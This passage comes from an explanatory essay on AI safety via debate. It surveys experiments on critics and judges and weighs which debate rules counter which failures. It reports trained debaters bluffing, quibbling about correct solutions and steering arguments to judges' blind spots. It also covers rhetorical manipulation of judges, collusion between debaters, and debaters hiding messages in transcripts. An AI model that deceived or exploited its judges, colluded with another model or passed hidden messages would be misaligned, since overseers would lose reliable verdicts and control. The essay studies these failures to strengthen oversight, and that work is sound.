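Alice can improve under such a judge as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still three times as likely to win as a wrong one (30% against 10%). But the critic may eventually become so persuasive that this difference disappears.

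Kenton and colleagues think the other team's problems were too easy. The debaters could already solve most of them, so that team limited private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to leave room for improvement. Wells and colleagues instead blamed rewarding the critic only for getting solutions rejected and letting it speak last. DeepMind's Bob had the same kind of reward and also spoke last, so these choices can't fully explain why the results differed.

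The length of the critiques might explain why the two studies' results differed. Wells and colleagues let critics write statements of up to 768 tokens, more than three times DeepMind's longest limit. But the studies also used different judges, debaters and problems, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the length mattered. Wells and colleagues suggested penalising critics for objections the other side could show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously.

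### Whether critics need training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They could then strengthen either side by choosing whichever of its statements the judge found most convincing, a method called best-of-N.

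| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles |
| How critics improve | Training | Training | Selecting the best of several critiques |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| May the critic concede? | Depends on the instruction | Yes | No |

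On the programming questions without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this. But using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

Even a winning critique could contain mistakes. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a branching path. The critic tried the formula on a junction with two dead ends, where it gives 6. The critic said the right figure was 4, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the program was correct fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the right figure is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first dead end, one to return and three more on average to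 reach the other.

The two teams disagree about whether critics need training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because Arcadia used best-of-N, which is much weaker than training, so Alice never learned to exploit the untrained critic's weaknesses. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critics.

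## Experiments on how judges are persuaded

The value of a debate depends on how its judge decides. DeepMind's critic, for example, kept bluffing when a weakened judge kept believing it. To study how judges decide, researchers have people or AI models judge debates about questions with known answers, then count the correct verdicts. In the first experiments, in 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text, as Carro and colleagues recount.

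### Quotations from a hidden text

Debate did better when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled human debaters argued for rival answers to a question about the story, and judges were more accurate than in consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

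The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which match the story word for word. A liar couldn't invent a passage, just as the debaters in the 2018 digit experiment couldn't fake a pixel. The liar could still leave out a damaging passage, but the opponent could quote it. In consultancy there is no opponent, so if the consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Khan and colleagues found that judges in consultancy made mistakes mainly because they couldn't get the key evidence out of the consultant.

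In debates, by contrast, most wrong verdicts happened because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, often by quoting the wrong passages. This was more than twice as common as a judge missing something through inattention. How much verified quotations help the honest side therefore depends on how well it chooses them.

Some judges in the 2023 study stopped the debate after one round and got the answer wrong. Michael and colleagues suggested making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or any sharp change of mind. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, their colleague Samuel Bowman set a stricter standard for verdicts than school debating does. Even a judge who thinks one debater argued much better should rule confidently for that side only if given good reason to believe its answer.

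### Judges who can see everything

Quotations from a hidden text give the judge new information, so these experiments can't show whether debate also helps a judge who already has all the information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic. Debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

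The researchers read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from a test of step-by-step logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often already identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that point.

The other 12 debates came from a test built around common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited the wrong answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The original case for debate assumes that the honest side only has to find one place where a lie doesn't fit the facts. These transcripts show that the judge must also recognise the misfit when someone points it out.

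### Rhetoric in detective stories

How a debater argues can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with 369 people, each of whom judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, and the debaters were not allowed to make up facts. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for picking the culprit.

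In most of the 68 debates, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques: long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first information they receive. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Suppose honest debaters normally win 60 debates out of 100, a 20-point advantage. If only the liars used such techniques, honest debaters would win about 51 and their advantage would almost disappear. If only the honest debaters used them, their advantage would rise to about 37 points. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used a technique, which is what training would probably produce.

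The estimated effects of individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had also screened the debates on six AI judges, and kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the side using the technique and none away from it. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. They may be a better guide to the effect of trained debaters, since training also selects whatever persuades a judge.

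After giving their verdict, only 30% of participants could say which side had used a technique. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the rest. Recognising the technique may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it, but people may also be quicker to notice a technique in an argument they have just rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the experiment used only four mystery stories and the honest side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier.

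Among the 242 participants who wrote explanations, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, but they haven't tested this.

### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a judge who already believes one debater's false opening statement. The other debater's reply may rely on premises that both know to be true but the judge doesn't accept, so a single line of argument might never change the judge's mind.

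Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people and questions about ten scientific and technological developments. One question was about the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. The true statement was that it had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. About half of the participants began with the right general belief about their topic, for example about whether anyone had achieved controlled fusion. Participants answered the specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

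Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the correction carried over. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but its size is uncertain. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and a group that guesses unusually badly at first tends to do better on a second try even if it learns nothing. The debate group's final score was also only about eight points above chance.

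Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the participants who read a debate on their own question, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A training system could therefore discard the less confident verdicts, but it would lose most of its data.

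The AI judges' results were mixed:

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could help them only a little.

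In other runs, the researchers told the AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate then significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false. Assigning a belief this way imitates human prejudice poorly. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

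### Judges that check objections

Elasky and colleagues studied how AI judges use criticism. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged it. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree improved on consultancy in three of five model pairings.

In the other two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also differed in whether they checked objections or treated them as testimony. Suppose Bob objects that Alice's load calculation leaves out the weight of the road surface. A judge who checks the objection adds that weight and sees whether the answer changes, while one who treats it as testimony merely notes that Bob disagrees.

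To measure checking, the researchers reviewed verdicts that had turned out correct and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. The accuracy changes below come from a discussion of their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

| Proposer and judge | Task | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | Change in accuracy from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
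| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 99% | 98% | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 82% | 31% | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 67% | 53% | +0.6 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In those pairings, the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise, so the critic seems to have replaced the judge's own work instead of adding to it. But a better critic and a judge that checked always appeared together, so we can't tell from five pairings whether either would be enough alone.

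Even judges that usually checked could be misled. The judge in the stronger Qwen pairing scored 0.875 for recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which explains part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conceded that judges were often "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. Their critics were free to be honest, but a critic with a reason to lie could easily exploit such a judge.

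Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 study, objected that this was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate. This matters because debate is supposed to work when the AI wants to deceive the judge. He also suspected that the original measure of success favoured debate, since it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong". The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which confirmed the gains in the three successful pairings.

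Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A judge willing to check the first criticism needed nothing more, and further statements didn't help a judge that wouldn't check it. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that a reply helped a weakened judge, because in that experiment the reply could correct a bluffing critic's false accusations.

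### Why the results differ

A debate can help a judge by supplying missing information or by pointing out an error in information the judge already has. The hidden-story experiments mostly tested whether debate could supply missing information, and they made that information easy to use. A judge who knows nothing about the subject can rely on a verified quotation, but still has to decide what it proves.

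Carro and colleagues' human judges also lacked information, but they had no source text to check the debaters' claims against. The gain was smaller than in the hidden-story experiments, though the questions were too different for a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues' judges knew only what the debaters chose to tell them about the crime. They couldn't check it either, so they had more reason to rely on a confident or technical style.

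In the programming and logic tasks, the judge could see everything, so a critic was useful only if it noticed errors the judge would have missed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate, because the critic has nothing to add when there is almost no gap and the judge can't follow the criticism when the gap is huge. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Their human judges, who were probably the furthest behind the debaters, still benefited.

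The experiments also made different comparisons. Khan and colleagues compared debate with unaided judges, Liu and colleagues compared debates with each other, and Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Judges can do better with debate than without help and still be swayed by rhetoric, so the good results from hidden stories are compatible with the bad ones from detective stories.

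### Several judges instead of one

All of these judges made some errors at random and others systematically. Systematic errors are more dangerous in AI debate because a debater can learn to exploit them. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury as a partial remedy. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking.

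Suppose a judge would be wrong about 500 of the 10,000 claims that a debate might end on. Alice wins if she can steer the debate to any of those 500. If three judges vote instead, and each is wrong about 500 claims independently of the others, a majority will be wrong about only about 73. But if all three are wrong about the same 500 claims, Alice can still win on any of them. Voudouris warns that when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

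Carro and colleagues tested this by combining their participants' answers into group verdicts. Under weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the participant's stated confidence, so one participant who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 30% confident.

| Human group verdicts | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

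Most of this improvement came from the debate, not from voting. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so weighted voting added only about four points. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. A jury is therefore most useful after the debate has made its members more likely to be right than wrong.

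Human judges were no more accurate after a jury-style discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%). Among identical AI judges, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges defending the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges defending the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time.

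That pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from several AI models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model got no benefit. The diverse judges had also received different demographic personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by diverse AI panels, which would have been the closest match to the proposal.

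Different models may also be less independent than they look. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from five strong AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the models shared most of their mistakes. Averaging judges' scores is also risky because one corrupted judge can shift the average by any amount. *RoPoLL* combines scores in a way that tolerates bad judges as long as they make up less than half the panel.

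None of these experiments tested the main danger that Voudouris describes. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so a debater couldn't search for a claim that would mislead most of the jury. An average accuracy of 65% is weak evidence of how well a jury would withstand such a search, because a strong debater would need to find only one of the 73 remaining blind spots.

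## Which rules answer which failures of AI debate

The old rules that carry over best to AI debate are those a program could enforce without understanding the question, such as a fixed answer format or a length limit. They mainly help against evasion and judges who favour long speeches. They do much less about obfuscated arguments, misleading truths and collusion, because debaters can use these without visibly breaking any rule.

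The evidence is uneven. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared results with and without the rule, and "tried" means they used it without such a comparison. "Proved" means there is a theorem about ideal players. "Analogy" means the case for the rule rests on human contests or general theory.

| Rule | Failure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Evasion | Analogy | A debater can answer a different question |
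| Concede or challenge each objection | Evasion | Tried, with human debaters | The judge must still decide the last point |
| Defining terms at the start | Shifting meaning | Analogy | Nobody knows which terms will matter |
| Naming one answer at the start | Shifting the answer | Tested, in the 2018 digit game | Few real answers are as definite as a digit |
| Questioning an earlier copy | Shifting meaning | Proved; tried in a rough human version | The copies may agree on something false |
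| Penalty for unintelligible statements | Obfuscated arguments | Analogy | Every step may be clear |
| Demand for proof of a named premise | Obfuscated arguments | Analogy | The critic doesn't know which premise to name |
| Sensitivity objection | Obfuscated arguments | Proved | Honest but fragile arguments also lose |
| Penalty for spurious objections | Judge hacking | Analogy | Someone has to recognise them |
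| Length limit on critics | Judge hacking | Tested, in preliminary training runs | It can cut useful explanations |
| Separate official who filters arguments | Judge hacking | Analogy | Debaters may fool the official |
| Jury | Judge hacking | Tested, with mixed results | Jurors share errors |
| Duty to disclose evidence | Misleading truths | Analogy | Someone has to know what is missing |
| Opposed rewards | Collusion | Tried | The debaters may care about something else |

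### Evasion and shifting meaning

The Tibetan defender's fixed answers and OpenAI's duty to concede or challenge are nearly the same rule, since both show whether a debater has replied. The Tibetan version also identifies the disputed premise. Suppose Bob objects that the bridge can't carry a 40-tonne lorry because last year's inspection set a limit of 25 tonnes. If Alice answers "the reason is not established", she denies that the inspection set that limit, and Bob can produce the report. If she answers "there is no pervasion", she accepts that the inspection set the limit but denies that this settles what the bridge can carry. The next round can deal with that point alone. OpenAI's version had a heavier penalty, since a debater who challenged an objection could lose the whole debate over it.

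School debating penalises evasion by treating an unanswered argument as conceded. This works only with a limit on the number of objections, because a limit on time or words still rewards the debater who raises the most objections. OpenAI's rules avoided this problem by sending only one disputed objection to the next round. An AI debate that treats unanswered arguments as conceded should have a similar limit.

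It is harder to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a word. Islamic debaters agreed on basic terms before they began, and Aristotle's respondent could ask what a question meant. Alice and Bob could likewise define "rating" at the start, but only if Bob foresaw that Alice would use the word. He needs no such foresight if he can question an earlier copy of Alice, because he can wait until the word matters and then ask the copy what it means, without the copy knowing why he is asking. No human tradition had an equivalent, so AI debate may be able to improve on the old rules here. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's human debaters, who could only imitate the procedure.

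Carro and colleagues used a different remedy in their experiments on prior beliefs. Each debater had to keep every argument consistent with one general position on the topic. One debater, for example, defended the false statement that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. That debater had to argue throughout as though no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. The researchers expected that, without this requirement, models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. They imposed the requirement in every debate, so their results don't show how much it helped. The rule also requires someone to write down both general positions beforehand, which is impractical for an open-ended question.

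The best direct test of making debaters commit to one answer is still the 2018 digit game, in which the honest side's lead grew sharply when the liar had to commit. This is encouraging for the many old rules against changing one's thesis, but the game didn't test whether they work when a debater can keep the same word, such as "rating", and shift its meaning.

### Three rules against one long argument

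Alice presents her load calculation, which has 4,000 steps. One step is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. We can apply an Indian, an Islamic and a modern rule to this case in turn.

Under the Nyāya rule, a speaker is at fault if neither the opponent nor the audience understands a statement after three attempts. Alice's steps may all be easy to understand, because each one multiplies a length by a weight or looks up the strength of a beam, but Bob can't check all 4,000. If the judges extended the rule to cover any argument too long to take in, an honest calculation of the same length would lose too.

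The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues includes a requirement much like the Nyāya rule, but it applies to the structure of an argument. The debaters agree at the start on how sub-claims combine into a conclusion. A debater who breaks a claim down in a way that is too hard to verify loses immediately, even if the breakdown is correct. This would stop Alice from hiding how her steps fit together, but she could still use the calculation, since she can truthfully say that the conclusion holds if all 4,000 steps are right.

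The Islamic request for proof lets Bob pick a premise and make Alice support it, which is valuable when he suspects a particular step. If he only knows that some step is wrong, the rule is nearly useless. He might pick step 2,317, which is correct, and Alice would prove it. Even 100 requests would give him only a 2.5% chance of reaching the wrong step.

Another Islamic objection, the refutation, doesn't require Bob to locate the error. He could show that Alice's method would also approve a bridge that has already collapsed. Unlike a penalty for length or complexity, this objection doesn't count against an honest argument whose method is sound. But it works only if the error is in the method. If Alice misread one measurement of this particular bridge, her method will give the right answer for every other bridge, and Bob will have no counterexample.

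Of these rules, only the sensitivity objection reliably defeats the argument, because Bob can raise it without knowing whether any step is right. But it also defeats an honest engineer's correct calculation of the same length.

How bad that is depends on the steps. Suppose each one is 99.99% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is then:

0.9999^4000 ≈ 0.67

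About a third of such calculations contain an error, even though each step is extremely reliable. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece rests on imprecise human judgement. This suspicion is right for a review of research, but less so for arithmetic, which a computer can check step by step. An AI debate could therefore leave the arithmetic to a program and apply the sensitivity limit to the rest.

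If Alice loses to a sensitivity objection, she has failed to prove her claim, but the claim may still be true. The Islamic rules treated a claimant who ran out of proofs the same way, and Dharmakīrti allowed contests that nobody won. If training treats every loss as a sign of a wrong answer, an honest model will learn to abandon true answers that it can't defend robustly. Allowing draws may not be enough to prevent this. When Kenton and colleagues tried it in preliminary runs, the results were no better than training without a critic.

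### Judge hacking

DeepMind's "Honest Broker" instruction shows that a debater may not follow a rule if there is no penalty for breaking it. The debater Bob lost reward for going over the word limit but not for misleading the judge, and by late in training he was quibbling about correct solutions.

The length limit has the best support of the rules against judge hacking, though the evidence comes from one research team and one kind of task. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, long-windedness had the largest estimated effect on verdicts, but jargon and fallacies each had about two-thirds of that effect, and a length limit doesn't keep either out of a short speech. The long-winded debaters also gave an extra supporting reason, which Nyāya debate would have counted as a fault. Limiting the number of reasons as well as the number of words might therefore help, but this suggestion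 is tentative because the effect of long-windedness was not statistically significant on its own.

The Nyāya penalty for censuring something faultless targets a critic like Bob more directly. School debating has a version for accusations of misused evidence, which works because the judge can check the source, but most of Bob's quibbles have no source to check. If he says that Alice should have specified whether the numbers were real or complex, the judge needs to know whether that matters to the problem, which is the kind of thing the judge was unsure about.

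O'Keefe's mediator would still need the debaters' help to recognise an improper argument. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* describes a simulated legal contest that two Irish academics, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, built from evidence in real court cases. The AI judges' legal conclusions depended substantially on the arguments they heard. An AI mediator would probably have the same weakness when ruling on an objection. It might be harder to sway if it saw only the disputed sentence and the relevant rule, but then it couldn't recognise a statement that is misleading only in context.

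Juries have limited experimental support. Voting added about four points to the accuracy of human judges after a debate, but most AI panels gained nothing significant. Letting AI judges argue among themselves didn't help in *SLMJury* either. In the best discussion, the group was right 87.04% of the time, slightly less often than its strongest member working alone (87.81%). A jury can correct a mistake that only one member makes, but a trained debater will look for mistakes that most members share.

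### Misleading truths

Alice may argue that a bridge is safe for lorries because none has ever fallen through it, without mentioning that the council has always banned them. A penalty for false statements doesn't apply, because what she says about the bridge's record is true. Courts deal with such omissions partly through disclosure, which gives each side access to the other's evidence. If Bob can read the council's records, he can mention the ban.

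AI developers could enforce disclosure better than courts do in one respect. A program can record every document Alice opened during the task and give Bob the same files, whereas a court can't see everything a lawyer has read. Those files don't include what Alice learned in training, but if Bob is a copy of the same model, he learned it too, which makes much of the disclosure automatic.

Access alone doesn't ensure that Bob notices what matters. In the experiments with hidden stories, both debaters could read the text, but judges still made mistakes when the honest debater quoted the wrong passages. The experiments also didn't compare equal with unequal access, so they support disclosure only indirectly. Requiring Alice to volunteer facts that hurt her case would help more, but it's unclear who would know if she withheld one.

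Disclosure also doesn't control a debater with an aim beyond winning. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters can stay honest and on task while using the transcript to pass on information they shouldn't. Bob has no reason to object if the hidden message doesn't affect who wins.

### Who decides that a rule was broken

If Alice can fool a judge about the bridge, she may also be able to fool the judge about whether she followed the rules. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most participants, who hadn't been trained to look for foul play, couldn't say which debater had used a manipulative technique, and only 11% could name the technique. A trained referee would presumably do better, but would also face debaters trained to hide what they were doing.

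A rule that penalises spurious objections can favour the dishonest side even when the referee judges most objections correctly. Suppose the referee is right about 60% of objections. Over many debates, Alice, who is dishonest, makes 40 spurious objections, while Bob, who is honest, makes 80 sound ones because there is more wrong with her case. The referee correctly penalises 24 of Alice's objections and wrongly penalises 32 of Bob's, so the rule hurts the honest side more. With these numbers, the referee has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the rule to help.

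A judge's mistakes may also do more damage in training than their number suggests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* compares learning from a judge's verdicts with ordinary learning, in which the learner sees the right answer after each attempt. If the feedback in ordinary learning is wrong *k* times, a good method's mistakes need not grow much faster than *k*. In learning via debate, some problems that lead to at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge lead to a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge errs *k* times. If *d* is 5 and the judge errs 100 times, the learner can make on the order of 500 mistakes. This is a worst case, and real training may go better, but it is a reason to avoid rules that give judges extra decisions to get wrong.

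The safest rules therefore need no judgement about the subject. A program can count words, match a quotation to its source, or check that a reply begins with one of the permitted answers. It can also list the objections that have received no reply, as judges in school debates do on a flow (their running notes of the arguments). These rules are limited, because a debater can obey all of them and still say something false.

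Letting the opponent enforce a rule creates a different problem. In *Purva Paksha versus AI*, a column about university teaching, Sengupta (2026) praises the Indian custom of stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent endorses it, and only then criticising it. This would protect well against attacks on a position nobody holds. But if Bob couldn't criticise Alice until she approved his summary, she could block his criticism by withholding approval. The Nyāya rule is safer because a debater has to restate only what the audience has already understood, though this again relies on the audience.

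*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes ArgRank, an automatic score for debaters that is meant to replace the judge's overall impression. It draws on the idea that a reasonable position survives attack in a rule-governed dialogue, and on methods for ranking the points in a network. The team also trained a model called DebateGPT to score well on ArgRank by debating itself. Charm wouldn't raise Alice's score, but she could still learn what the formula rewards. Medieval disputation also showed that a liar can do well by being consistent, so a score that rewards consistency may favour a careful liar over an honest debater who makes a slip.

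### Collusion and the need for rivalry

Most of the old rules take effect only when one side objects, demands proof or challenges a quotation, so if Bob wants Alice's answer to win, he can concede every point without breaking the rules.

The Nyāya penalty for missing a fault is a partial exception because it applies to Bob's silence, but somebody other than Bob still has to notice the fault. Tibetan bystanders can join the questioning, and a medieval master could raise an objection that the students had missed. An AI debate could similarly add a second critic and reward it for finding errors that Bob left out. This is only an analogy. Human rivals at least have separate careers, but a second critic would work badly if it were another copy of the same model with the same hidden aim. In DeepMind's experiment, one model played both Alice and Bob.

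Making the rivalry stronger has a cost of its own. Robin Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models two debaters who each hold part of a good answer. Suppose the answer is worth 1.0 to each of them if both contribute what they know, and 0.7 if both hold back and argue only for themselves. Anyone who holds back also gets a bonus, λ, for playing to win. The first debater will contribute only if:

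1.0 > 0.7 + λ

The bonus that encourages Bob to attack Alice can also stop him from completing her answer. If the bonus is above 0.3, both hold back what they know and the judge gets the worse answer. Below 0.3, they share it.

In a related result, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs problems that opposed debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters would solve after a fixed number of mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative procedure in which two experts have up to five turns to try to settle their disagreement together in front of a weaker judge. This procedure closely resembles Nyāya discussion (vāda), whereas debate between assigned sides is closer to disputation (jalpa).

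Nyāya philosophers reserved discussion for people who already wanted the truth. AI debate has to work even if the debaters don't want the truth, so a cooperative procedure like discussion is a poor check on a model whose honesty is in doubt. It makes more sense for models that people trust to be honest but not to be right. For models whose honesty is in doubt, the main defence is still to give the debaters opposed rewards, though it is uncertain whether they care about the reward.

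### How AI debaters and judges differ from people

Most of these traditions relied on capable judges. Tibetan listeners have thousands of hours of practice, and a medieval master knew more than the students. The judge in AI debate is usually weaker than the debaters, so rules that rely on the audience to decide whether a statement is intelligible or a premise is self-evident, for example, lose the most effectiveness when applied to AI debate. The closest human parallels to this weaker judge are common-law juries and lay judges in school debating, and both traditions control what those judges hear or how debaters speak to them.

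Human debaters also face the same opponents repeatedly, so a trick that beats a monk's classmates soon stops working. In DeepMind's training without a critic, repetition instead reinforced such tricks, because the judge never changed. Kenton and colleagues found that Alice learned to exploit the judge sooner when trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, whereas each piece of mathematics has to be learned separately. A trick that works once is therefore likely to work again, and training finds it quickly.

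A judge that learns might restore some of the human protection. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 experiment with images. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell in consultancy as the AI became more capable, but stayed level in debate. When the judge was trained too, debate was about as effective as consultancy. Even with a fixed judge, debate hardly did better than combining the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image. These results suggest that the opponent mainly made the judge harder to exploit, and that training the judge can achieve much of the same effect. Images are a narrow test, however, because neither side has to construct an argument.

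Opponents in the older traditions usually knew different things. An Islamic jurist might know a text that the other had never read. Two copies of one AI model know the same things, and in Robin Young's model such a debate has no advantage over a single AI that criticises its own work. If *K* is the score that the better model can reach alone and *η* measures the useful knowledge that only the other has, the gain from debate is:

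√(K² + η²) − K

With *K* at 0.8, a small amount of extra knowledge (*η* = 0.1) adds only 0.006. Six times as much extra knowledge adds 0.2, more than thirty times the gain. This favours debates between different models. But the formula assumes that the debaters can't fool whatever scores the answer. In DeepMind's experiment, debate between copies of one model still did better than training without a critic, probably because the critic kept Alice from fooling the judge.

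Shame and reputation also have no direct counterpart in AI debate. An AI debater has no reputation to protect between debates unless its developers build the consequences of its conduct into its reward.

### Penalties that a program can apply

Someone who favours the old rules could reply that reward enforces rules better than shame does. A debating league depends on thousands of judges who interpret its rules differently, and nobody knows how often Indian assemblies enforced the 22 points of defeat. A training system can check every speech in millions of debates and apply the same deduction each time. DeepMind's system did this for Bob's word limit. It also replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 if the debater did not separate its private reasoning from its public answer in the required way.

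The reply has some force even if a program misses most violations. In DeepMind's game, a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns Bob 0.125. If a program detects only one quibble in five and deducts 0.7 each time, he loses an average of 0.14 per quibble, which is more than he gains. If the program also wrongly penalises 5% of his sound objections, he loses an average of only 0.035 per sound objection, so he will still make any that is likely to win a vote. A human league could not penalise people often enough to rely on such averages.

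But this assumes that the program keeps detecting one quibble in five. Training will push Bob towards the kinds it misses, and after a while it may detect almost none. A consistent penalty also quickly trains debaters to follow a rule's wording, but not necessarily its purpose. If Alice has to begin each reply with a permitted answer, she may learn to write "I accept" and take it back in the next sentence. The designer would then have to enter "I accept" in a record that Alice can't change, much as Burley's respondent had to grant the starting statement whenever it came up again.

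So the reply works for rules about length, quotation and the form of an answer, which the program can check directly. It is much weaker for rules about relevance, spurious objections and misleading truths, because the program then has to judge the subject matter, and debaters can learn to exploit its judgement as they would any other judge's.

### A test of fixed answers

The Tibetan rule of fixed answers would be a good one to test first, because a program can enforce it and it addresses a failure that OpenAI observed repeatedly. Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment is a useful model. They made people read every turn before giving a verdict, and excluded 31 of the 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast.

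The new experiment could run as follows:

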